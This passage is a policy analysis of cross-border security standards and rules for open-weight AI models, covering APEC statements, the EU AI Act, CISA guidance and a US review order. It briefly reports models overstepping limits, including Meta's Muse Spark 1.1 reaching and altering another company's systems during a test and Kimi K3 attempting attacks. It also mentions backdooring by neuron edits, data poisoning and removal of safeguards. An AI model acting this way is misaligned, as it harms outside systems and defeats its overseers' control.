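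The digital ministers of APEC (2026), the forum of Pacific economies that includes China and the United States, met in Chengdu on 23 July with China in the chair. In the Chengdu Statement, they "encourage" members to "support open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance". APEC's release (2026) describes the statement as a consensus. A separate forum repeated the sentence the next day in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

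APEC's ministers defined neither "open-source" nor "strong security assurance". Under the labels the G7 had approved two months earlier, none of the 68 models in RedMonk's sample counted as open source. The United States has therefore endorsed two texts that appear to use the term differently. A Chinese minister could read the Chengdu sentence as support for Qwen and Kimi, and an American one could reply that those models lack strong assurance. On the day of the meeting, CAISI and UK AISI published their finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The vagueness of the sentence probably made agreement possible. The sentence still links support for open models to security, and either country can cite it when asking the other's developers for evidence.

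Interior and security ministers from the five countries behind the guidance on AI agents (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The Five Country Ministerial (2026) reports that they discussed the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". This was the closest any of the three meetings came to addressing which models are safe to publish, but the ministers did not say what the characteristics are.

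They used stronger wording about industry and "committed to deepen collaboration" with it, including on timely access to frontier models for cyber security. This access gives defenders a head start only while a capable model is still closed.

### Which countries have to agree

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups that could write standards. It rates each group on how quickly it could respond to new developments, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it has.

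| Group | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Worldwide membership, as in ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

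The ratings are the paper's own judgements, made when American companies had a clearer lead in open-weight models, and the first row now looks doubtful for these models. Governments with similar values can agree on a danger threshold more quickly, but Chinese companies publish most of the models it would apply to. A threshold agreed without China would mostly constrain developers in the countries that wrote it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the same limitation because China has not joined.

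Standards for signatures, hashes and bills of materials are better suited to a worldwide body. They involve no judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and a developer in China and a hospital in Germany both benefit from using the same format. The body's slow procedure also does less damage here, because file formats change less often than attacks on safeguards do.

### Shared terms and mappings

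Countries can bring their standards closer without merging them, most easily by using the same terms. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, meant to give other standards a "common language", with comments open until 18 December. ETSI's standard cites an earlier edition of the taxonomy. The US government's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" makes it harder to agree on terms, because most other people use that term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans.

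A mapping shows which requirements in one document correspond to those in another. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST, ISO and the EU. That makes up to 1,275 combinations to judge, and 51 of them must be checked again whenever one of the frameworks is revised.

Mappings save companies work, but a link between two requirements doesn't make them equal. Suppose an adopter wants to know whether a file is the one the developer published:

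| Document | What it asks for | Would a blank or "unknown" entry be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's standard | The developer publishes hashes of the components it shares | No |
| G7 bill of materials | Whoever compiles the list enters the model's hash | Yes, if they don't have the file |
| AI agents guidance | The user verifies that components come from trusted sources | It doesn't ask for a hash |

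A mapping would reasonably connect all three. A developer that meets ETSI's requirement can fill in the G7 entry, but a supplier with a complete G7 list may still not meet ETSI's. A useful mapping therefore has to show which requirements are related and which is stricter.

### Mutual recognition and legal presumption

Mutual recognition of test results goes further, but none of the documents above provides for it. Open weights would make foreign test results easier to verify. When a country accepts a foreign certificate for hardware, it has to trust that the laboratory tested a typical unit. A certificate for an open-weight model can list the hashes of the tested files, so a sceptical government can download identical files and repeat a few of the tests.

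To recognise another country's security certificate for a model, a country would need to accept the other's testing methods, which is hard while institutes use different token limits and tools. The certificate would also lapse once a company fine-tuned the model, unless a rule said which changes are small enough to ignore. No one has yet shown how to write such a rule safely, because editing a few neurons can be enough to plant a backdoor.

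The EU has the strongest tool, the harmonised standard, because following it is voluntary but brings a legal advantage, the presumption of conformity. This presumption begins only after the European Commission has checked the finished standard and published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, and it covers only the legal requirements that the standard deals with.

A company can comply without following such standards, but it has to prove that its own method is good enough. Companies outside Europe often follow the standards too, because this is the simplest way to sell in Europe.

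Meeting ETSI's standard EN 304 223 does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no related EU directive or regulation, and the Commission addressed its request for standards under the Act to CEN and CENELEC. A company that meets all of ETSI's requirements would therefore still have to show separately that it complies with the Act. If the Commission gave the standard legal effect, developers in China and the United States would have a commercial reason to publish hashes and document their training data. They would have no similar reason to test what an attacker could do with the weights, because the standard does not require such testing and the presumption would cover only what the standard covers.

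## How common standards could affect adoption by governments and companies

One hope behind aligned standards is that more governments and companies would then use open-weight models. The argument has three steps:

1. Buyers can't easily tell a secure model from an insecure one. They avoid open-weight models, or they pay for checks that the next buyer has to repeat.
2. A recognised standard would let somebody check a model once and produce evidence that other buyers can reuse.
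3. If countries aligned their standards, the same evidence would count in all of them.

A developer that tests its model carefully, but whose customers can't distinguish it from a careless rival, has a problem similar to that of someone selling a good used car. Buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only an average price, so its owner has little reason to sell. Özcan and colleagues point out that without a universal standard, outsiders can only take a developer's word that a release is safe.

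The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that buyers hold back because they doubt the models' security. If a bank rejects a model for its poor Portuguese, a security certificate will not change that decision.

### An invented cost example

Suppose a small company has built a tool that summarises medical letters using an open-weight model, and wants to sell it to hospitals in three countries.

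| Country | Separate assessments | One assessment and two mappings |
|---|---|---|
| First | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Second | €120,000 | €25,000 |
| Third | €120,000 | €25,000 |
| Total | €360,000 | €170,000 |

For each mapping, the company compares its existing evidence with the new country's requirements and tests only what is missing. With n countries, a full assessment costing A and a mapping costing M, alignment saves

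(n − 1)(A − M) = 2 × €95,000 = €190,000

The saving leads to adoption only in some cases. If the company expects to earn €250,000 after its other costs, spread evenly over the three countries, separate assessments would leave it with a loss of €110,000. Selling in only one country would also lose money, because the company would earn about €83,000 there and pay €120,000 for the assessment. With aligned standards it would make a profit of €80,000, and hospitals in all three countries would get a tool they couldn't otherwise have bought. Alignment changes the decision only for tools that would earn between €170,000 and €360,000. A company that expected to earn €500,000 would sell the tool anyway and keep the saving, and one that expected €100,000 would stay out under either system.

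The estimate for mapping could easily be too low. If the second country requires a different way of testing agents, the company may have to redo most of the work, which would bring M close to A. The company also pays again whenever it moves to a new base model. Four versions would cost €680,000 even with aligned standards.

Another adopter can reuse only part of the evidence. A check that the model's files are intact and free of malicious code is valid for anyone who uses those files, but a test of whether the tool leaks patients' records applies only to that tool. If €40,000 of the original €120,000 paid for checks on the files, a bank that uses the same model for something else would save at most €40,000.

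### What holds adopters back

The best evidence that security concerns hold back adoption is a 2025 survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, described in McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*. McKinsey conducted it with the Mozilla Foundation and one other foundation. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* reports that 56% of respondents named security and compliance as a leading barrier to adopting open-source AI, and 45% named uncertainty about long-term support and updates. Where an organisation's leaders preferred proprietary tools, "security, risk, and control over system" was a top reason 72% of the time.

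IDC (2024), a market research company, asked 891 respondents about their main criteria for choosing a model, and 41.1% named performance, 35.3% cost and 28.2% policy compliance. The survey also covered closed models and is more than two years old, but the order is plausible. Buyers first look for a model that does the job at an acceptable price, and may then reject it on security grounds.

| Possible obstacle | Evidence | Could a common security standard remove it? |
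|---|---|---|
| Security and compliance | Named by 56% in McKinsey's survey | Partly, if regulators and customers accept the evidence |
| Long-term support | Named by 45% in the same survey | Only a little, by making developers say how long they will maintain a model |
| Performance | The most common criterion in IDC's survey | No |
| Cost | The second most common criterion | Only the cost of checking |
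| Skills | No figure in either set of results, though the largest models need expensive servers and people who can run them | No |
| Political origin | Government bans on DeepSeek's services | Only where the objection is technical |

McKinsey's category combines two obstacles that a standard would affect differently. A standard can give adopters worried about compliance a document that their regulators accept, even if it hardly improves security. Adopters worried about backdoors need reliable tests for finding them, which do not exist yet.

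Companies' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the first step. Tech Newsday's *Open Source AI Adoption Surges With Cost Savings* (2025) reports a Linux Foundation finding that 89% of organisations using AI already used some open-source AI, and that two-thirds considered it cheaper to deploy than proprietary tools. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, which hosts web applications and passes their requests to AI models. The open-weight share of the text Vercel handled rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Most of the standards in the previous section were drafts or had only just come out, so they can't explain much of this adoption. Gillin's interviewees mainly talk about price and about simple tasks that don't need the best model.

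Open-weight models look marginal by other measures. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) says that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' production use of AI through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and benefits if readers find this worrying. The figure also leaves out models that companies run on their own machines. Still, this figure and Vercel's could both be right, since Vercel's customers are largely software developers who can switch models quickly. A standard has more to offer hospitals and banks, which can't switch as quickly.

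Security also leads some organisations to choose open-weight models. An engineering leader at the software security company Chainguard told ITPro that organisations in heavily regulated industries use open-source AI tools for their transparency. Organisations that run a model themselves also control where their data goes. Some of these organisations would have adopted open-weight models without a standard, while others under the same rules are still waiting for one.

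### What earlier schemes achieved

Nobody has measured how a common standard affects the adoption of open-weight models, because no such standard has been in force long enough. Older schemes offer some evidence on each step by which a standard could affect adoption.

In a 2006 study, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found that American factories grew faster after being certified to ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, and that better operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it hard to learn about suppliers, as the first two steps predict. The comparison with open-weight models is limited, because anyone can change a certified model and pass it on, while a certified factory keeps making similar goods.

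FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, is closer to the second step. One agency assesses a service and others can reuse the result. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2019 that authorisations at 24 large agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years, though 15 of the agencies said they also used cloud services outside the programme. The growth is weak evidence that reuse causes adoption, since agencies were required to use FedRAMP and were moving to the cloud anyway. GAO found in 2024 that an authorisation could cost from tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

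FedRAMP requires the provider to keep monitoring the service and fixing faults. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for downloaded copies, but a company that hosts the model could, so a scheme like FedRAMP would suit hosted copies much better than downloaded ones.

For the third step, the Common Criteria arrangement shows that countries can agree to accept one another's security certificates and keep doing so for decades. In 2014, though, its members lowered the highest level of scrutiny at which they generally recognise foreign certificates, except for products tested against jointly written requirements. Governments were evidently unwilling to rely on each other for the more demanding tests. The scheme's achievements are also hard to judge. GAO reviewed the American part in 2006 and found no performance measures that would show whether it was effective.

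A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product, so a customer who installs a security update may no longer be running the version the laboratory tested. Fine-tuned and compressed copies of a model would raise the same problem.

Security labels for household devices are simpler than standards for AI models. A 2020 British experiment found that a label made shoppers more likely to choose a device and willing to pay more for it. That finding may not apply to companies, because a shopper has only a few minutes to judge a doorbell camera and can't test it, while a bank has a security department that will want to see the test results. There appears to be no published estimate of how much Singapore's label agreements with Finland and Germany increased sales or improved security.

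The best measurements of the effects of aligning standards come from trade. Maggie Xiaoyang Chen and Aaditya Mattoo (2008) found that regional agreements on product standards increased trade between the participating countries, but not necessarily with others. Harmonised standards could even reduce exports from countries outside the agreement. This gives some support to the third step, but it also suggests a risk for open-weight models, because China publishes most of the leading ones and has signed none of the cyber agencies' joint guidance.

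Judging by the older schemes, common standards could plausibly increase adoption moderately among cautious buyers, especially where a government orders its agencies to accept shared evidence. The older schemes give no reason to expect a surge among developers, who have already adopted open-weight models without certificates.

### CISA's open-source guidance

On 30 July 2026, CISA published *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*, a guide for federal agencies. According to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, CISA calls ordinary open-source software "no more or less risky than other software" and says its main advantage is that agencies can inspect the code themselves.

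Agencies are supposed to judge a project by four things, which *Open Source Code Just as Secure as Proprietary Software* lists:

- **Codebase:** how recently someone updated it, what flaws people have found, and which other software it needs.
- **Community:** who maintains it, and whether a foundation or company supports them.
- **Conduct:** how the project is run, including how it handles reports of flaws.
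- **Configuration:** whether the default settings are secure.

These questions don't suit model weights well. Nobody can read 27 billion numbers as they would read code, and a model that has not changed for nine months may simply be finished. CISA's stated reason for treating AI differently is that a developer can release a model under an open-source licence without disclosing the training data, which may leave an agency unable to establish where the model came from or whether someone manipulated it during development. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* that agencies should not class an AI system as open source for risk management until they have verified that its main components, including the training data, are transparent. Otherwise, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, they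 should treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly.

Almost every leading open-weight model falls into this stricter category because hardly any developers publish their training data. The immediate effect is therefore probably slower adoption on sensitive networks. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's work on open-source software, particularly praised its treatment of unverifiable models on such networks.

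A common standard could follow CISA's approach by treating models from Alibaba and Meta equally and letting developers leave the stricter category by publishing more information. This approach also doesn't obviously disadvantage open-weight models, since customers of closed models usually can't see the training data either. But even full access to the data would not prove that a model hasn't been poisoned, because 250 poisoned documents are very hard to find among billions.

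### Shared testing for American agencies

On 18 March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps develop tests for USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models. The two agencies also plan guidelines for assessing a model before use and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* adds that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

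Within one government, a small agency that cannot afford its own testers can check results from a shared platform before deciding what to buy. GSA says it wants agencies to adopt AI faster as well as more securely, so it has an interest in both increasing sales and warning about security problems. CAISI's role helps manage this conflict, provided that it can publish unwelcome results.

The agreement covers AI in general, but it may help closed models more than open ones. Test results for a service on USAi apply to the version that agencies can use there. If an agency downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own documents, the fine-tuned model needs another test, for which the shared results are only a starting point.

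### Bans on Chinese models

Several governments have restricted DeepSeek without any security test of its weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia soon barred it from government use, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app. The authorities were mainly worried about where users' data went and who could demand to see it.

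Most of these measures concern DeepSeek's app or online service, which sends data to the company's servers, not copies of the weights that a ministry runs itself. The Czech cyber agency made this distinction in July 2025, when it warned public bodies against DeepSeek's products but exempted open models run locally without contact with the company's servers.

In the summer of 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a broader measure, a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models (Amodei, 2026, *Our position on open-weights models*). By September, according to Mozilla, the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

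A common standard would change some of these decisions and leave others alone:

| Reason for a ban | Would evidence from a common standard help? |
|---|---|
| The developer receives users' data | Hardly, because running the model locally already solves this |
| The weights may contain a backdoor | Somewhat, since inspection and a record of the model's origin lower the risk without removing it |
| The model repeats a government's propaganda | Yes, because testers can measure it and adopters can compare the results |
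| Using the model helps a rival's industry | No |

Officials don't always say why they have banned a model, so its developer can't know what evidence would satisfy them. Chang and colleagues found that a publisher's country is an incomplete guide to a model's technical origin, so a ban based on nationality may also cover the wrong models. If a government published its reasons for a ban, it would be possible to lift the ban once someone had addressed them.

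### The Microsoft and Nvidia paper

Companies can set expectations for their own customers without waiting for governments. On 16 October 2026, Microsoft announced a joint paper with Nvidia in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026). The joint paper offers adopters a shared list of risks with tests and controls. According to Markovic, the list has 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

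The paper's main message is that adopters take over work that the provider of a closed model would normally do. They have to add filters, watch for abuse and decide who may change the weights. They should confirm a model's origin before testing its behaviour. If nobody has signed the files, adopters should record the model's integrity as an unresolved risk.

The five categories also help show how much of this work a shared assessment could replace. The entries in this table are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

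| Category | What a shared assessment could establish | What the adopter still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Whether the files are intact and how the model responds to known attacks | Which tools and passwords its own agent can reach |
| Data protection | Whether the model repeats private text from its training | Where its own records go and how long it keeps them |
| Content | How often the model produces harmful text on standard tests | What its own users are likely to ask for |
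| People and AI | Very little | Whether staff accept wrong answers without checking |
| Bias | Differences between groups on standard tests | Effects on its own patients or job applicants |

A certificate could shorten an adopter's work but not replace it, for the reasons in the right-hand column. Similarly, Microsoft's Michael Scovetta says that companies need to understand what they use a model for and what could go wrong in that use.

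Adopters also take on legal risk. The law firm Cooley's guide *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that those who host a model themselves may have no provider that has agreed to cover claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. Meeting a standard can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but the company must still pay any damages it owes. Some adopters may therefore prefer to rent an open-weight model from a hosting company that will sign a contract. The contract gives them much of what supporters hope a standard would provide, though they lose some of the control that made open weights attractive.

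Microsoft and Nvidia stand to gain if companies run more AI. Gillin reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the main model hub, in September for nearly $13 billion. Nvidia also signs models and helps write advice on which models to trust. The paper's advice is still sensible, and nearly all of it would apply to a model from any hub.

### Large firms, false assurance and protectionism

A standard adds a fixed cost, which large firms can bear more easily. If an assessment costs €120,000, a supplier with 100 customers needs to recover €1,200 from each, while a supplier with three customers needs to recover €40,000 from each. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) raises a related concern about business models, arguing that American rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

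Small businesses would benefit from security evidence that someone else had paid for, since few of them can inspect a model's weights. The Linux Foundation found that they adopt open-source AI at higher rates than large businesses do. The fair solution is probably for governments or large buyers to fund tests of widely used models and publish the results, so that small suppliers, such as volunteers who compress models for free, don't have to pay auditors. Publishing hashes and signatures costs so little that a standard could require it of every supplier.

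False assurance is a more serious danger. In 2006, Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that did not, and found that those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, so the seal was most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. A certificate for open-weight models would attract untrustworthy developers in the same way if they could get it by filling in a form.

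Even an honest certificate can mislead people who don't read it closely. A hospital might see that a model is "certified" and skip its own tests, although the laboratory checked only that the files were genuine. The certificate should therefore give the hashes of the tested files, the attacks the testers tried, the important things they didn't test and an expiry date. It should also state that it doesn't show whether the model was safe to publish, because people might otherwise think that someone had settled that question.

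Governments can also use standards to hide protectionism. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) suggests that American agencies should prefer secure, high-performing American open-weight models to closed ones where they need to run or adapt models themselves. Hedlin says openly that the aim is partly to compete with China, and warns that if the United States proposed safety rules for open-weight models but had none capable enough to be covered, the rules could look like a pretext for holding back China's industry.

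A country is entitled to support its own developers, but it should do so openly. A purchasing rule that explicitly requires American models is easier to recognise and challenge than a security standard that only American companies can meet because it requires a visit from an American laboratory. In Chen and Mattoo's study of trade, outsiders lost out where an agreement limited mutual recognition to goods made in the member countries. A standard for open-weight models would be more convincing if Alibaba's models could pass it and some American models failed.

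### Sovereignty and supply

Many governments want open-weight models because they don't want to depend on a foreign company's service. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. Of those 40, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so more than half rely on weights that someone else published.

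Having its own copy of an open-weight model gives a country more control than a subscription would, because nobody can switch the copy off, but it doesn't make the country independent. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models would replace one European dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach with Huawei's in telecommunications, where the profit and influence come from what customers buy to go with the free or cheap product. An adopter can limit that influence by running a Chinese model on hardware and software from other suppliers.

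The supply of new models is less certain than that of existing copies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar the companies from releasing such models publicly. Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech in Shanghai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the speech also called for security and control, and concludes that China hasn't decided how to balance these with openness. Public releases have continued since, including Moonshot AI's most capable model in November.

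CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, examines what an end to open releases would mean for countries that want their own AI. American models are not a safe alternative for smaller states. In *Open or closed AI?*, Jaipragas (2026) argues that the United States and China have both shown they would cut the rest of the world off from frontier models, and the American signals include an export directive from June 2026. Jaipragas advises smaller countries not to choose a side early.

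If China stopped publishing open-weight models, a ministry that had built a service on Qwen could keep using its copy, but no security standard could oblige Alibaba to publish a successor. The copy would fall behind closed models, and attackers would keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

Aligned standards would make it easier to switch models, however. If the ministry had tested Qwen with methods that other countries also used, it could run the same tests on a model from Mistral or Reflection, and might find that another government had already done so. Its requirements would describe what a model has to do and would not be tied to one developer's products. The ministry could also keep a verified archive of the model files and their hashes. After a ban, people would get old Chinese models from unofficial copies, and a hash recorded beforehand would be the quickest way to identify a genuine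 copy.

A government that chooses open weights for sovereignty should therefore estimate the cost of replacing the model before adopting it. In the invented example, moving the medical tool to a new base model would cost another €170,000 under aligned standards and €360,000 without them. The lower cost might persuade a cautious health ministry to adopt an open-weight model, because it would know it could afford to replace the model later.

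## Whether common rules can be enforced across borders

An authority can enforce a rule only against someone it can identify and has some power over. For an open-weight model, that could be the developer, the hub that distributes its files, a cloud company that runs it, a company that builds it into a product, or the end user. These parties are often in different countries.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with 32 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and publishes it on an American model-hosting site under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence. An American cloud company rents out access to it, a German company builds it into accounting software, and thousands of people keep private copies.

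| Party | Who has jurisdiction | What an authority can compel | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in Hangzhou | China, and the EU for models supplied there | Tests, documents, or a delay before publication | Stay out of the EU and ignore its fines |
| American hub | The United States, and the EU for its European service | Removing a page or blocking a country | Use another hub or share the files directly |
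| American cloud company | The United States, and any country where it has data centres or customers | Checking customers and closing accounts | Rent elsewhere or buy hardware |
| German product company | Germany and the EU | Checks, updates, incident reports, withdrawal from sale | Stop selling in the EU |
| Owner of a private copy | The country where they live | Punishment for crimes | Stay anonymous, or live where the police won't act |

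### EU duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and offering it for download on a public hub counts as supplying it. The Act therefore applies to a developer in Hangzhou that offers such a model on a public hub.

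These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

| Duty | Closed model | Openly licensed model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
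| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the model against cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

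To qualify for the EU exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. A model that the G7 would call Weights Available does not qualify, so the difference between the two lower G7 tiers has legal consequences in the EU, even though it matters little for misuse.

### The compute threshold

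The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much, which brings the total to six. For the example model,

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴

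The model's training compute is 29% of the AI Act's threshold, and the developer would have to train the model on about 52 trillion tokens to reach it. The developer therefore needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Act does not require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, sign the files or say how long it will maintain them.

Much larger models can also stay below the threshold. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion weights that used 40 billion per token would need about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens.

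The threshold is easy to state, but it measures training compute rather than danger, so it would miss a small biological model that could help someone design a virus. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges that the model's abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. Although anyone can count the published weights, the Commission may need the developer's help to apply the formula, because only the developer knows for certain how many tokens it used in training.

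The Act does not forbid developers from publishing a model with systemic risk, but they would have to reduce the risk knowing that users can remove the safeguards. They would therefore probably need worst-case tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Under the voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance, the duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

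### The Commission's powers over a foreign developer

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Open weights make evaluation easier because the Commission can download the model without asking the developer, but collecting a fine is harder. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose that business, but a start-up with no European office or customers could ignore the Commission. If the start-up's model qualifies for the open-source exemption, it doesn't need a representative in the EU.

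An order to withdraw the model would also have limited effect, because the developer could delete its page on the hub but the private copies would keep working. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can recall, and the new powers do not change that.

Developers can also try to keep their models out of the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights from people and companies based there. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly ruled out the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties. That company would then have to give the Commission documents that only the developer has, which is a strong reason to choose another model.

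### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The guidelines also cover people who change a model. As a rule of thumb, they become its provider if their changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then apply only to the changes, such as the data they added.

The limit is a third of 2.9 × 10²⁴, or about 9.6 × 10²³ operations. To reach it, the German company would have to train the 32-billion-weight model on 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on 200 million tokens of accounting records would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.004% of the limit.

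If nobody knows how much computing the original model took, the limit for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10²³ operations. The German company would reach that with about 174 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its training figures secret therefore lowers the limit at which its customers become providers, although few of them will train on nearly that much text.

The rule suits ordinary adopters, because a small company doesn't have to document a model it has barely changed. But because the limit is measured in computing, the rule also exempts nearly everyone who makes a model more dangerous. Restoring the biology knowledge filtered out in *Deep Ignorance* took about 300 million tokens of training, which would be 0.006% of the limit for the example model. Removing refusals can take less, and adding a backdoor by editing seven neurons takes almost no computing.

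### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to design products securely, list their software components and fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. They can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

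The German company is a manufacturer under this law because it sells accounting software under its own name. It must exercise due diligence over the components it builds in, including free ones from abroad. If the model turns out to have a serious flaw in year three, the company must deal with it even if the developer in Hangzhou no longer supports the model. It could fine-tune the model, add a filter or switch to another model.

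This gives the EU indirect influence over the developer. If European manufacturers need signed files and a record of how a model was made, they will prefer developers who provide them.

The law has several limits:

- **Free publication.** It does not cover open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights for free in order to sell a related service might not qualify for this exemption.
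- **Bare weights.** The law defines software as computer code, and it is unclear whether a file of numbers fits that definition. Any code published with the weights clearly does.
- **Online services.** An ordinary website falls outside the law, but a remote service that a product needs in order to work is covered along with the product.
- **Medical devices.** These have their own rules, so a tool that summarises patients' letters could fall outside the law if it counts as a medical device.
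- **Hubs.** A recital explains that merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market.

The Cyber Resilience Act is about whether a product is safe to use. It does not require the German company to consider what a criminal could do with another copy of the model.

### The American review

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test a model before publishing it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary review based on classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

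The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing models. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web, but Trump rejected it in May because it might weaken America's lead.

The order does not mention open-weight models, and their position changed during August:

- **4 August.** White House officials briefed companies on the review framework. Three people familiar with it said that it would not apply to open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that exempt models might still face a review if they made a leap in ability.
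- **13 August.** The White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached frontier-level abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), which cited a report in WIRED.
- **10 September.** The White House had still not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the change had gone through.

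The original exemption is hard to defend on security grounds. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached and altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, the successor could have skipped the review because Meta would have no way to recall it.

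*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption for open-weight models as covering those made by American companies. Ending the exemption would bring those models into the review, but a voluntary American review would still have no power over Chinese developers.

Participation may not really be voluntary for American companies. MacCarthy thinks they can hardly refuse while the government can threaten export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that participants may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results.

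### The September accord

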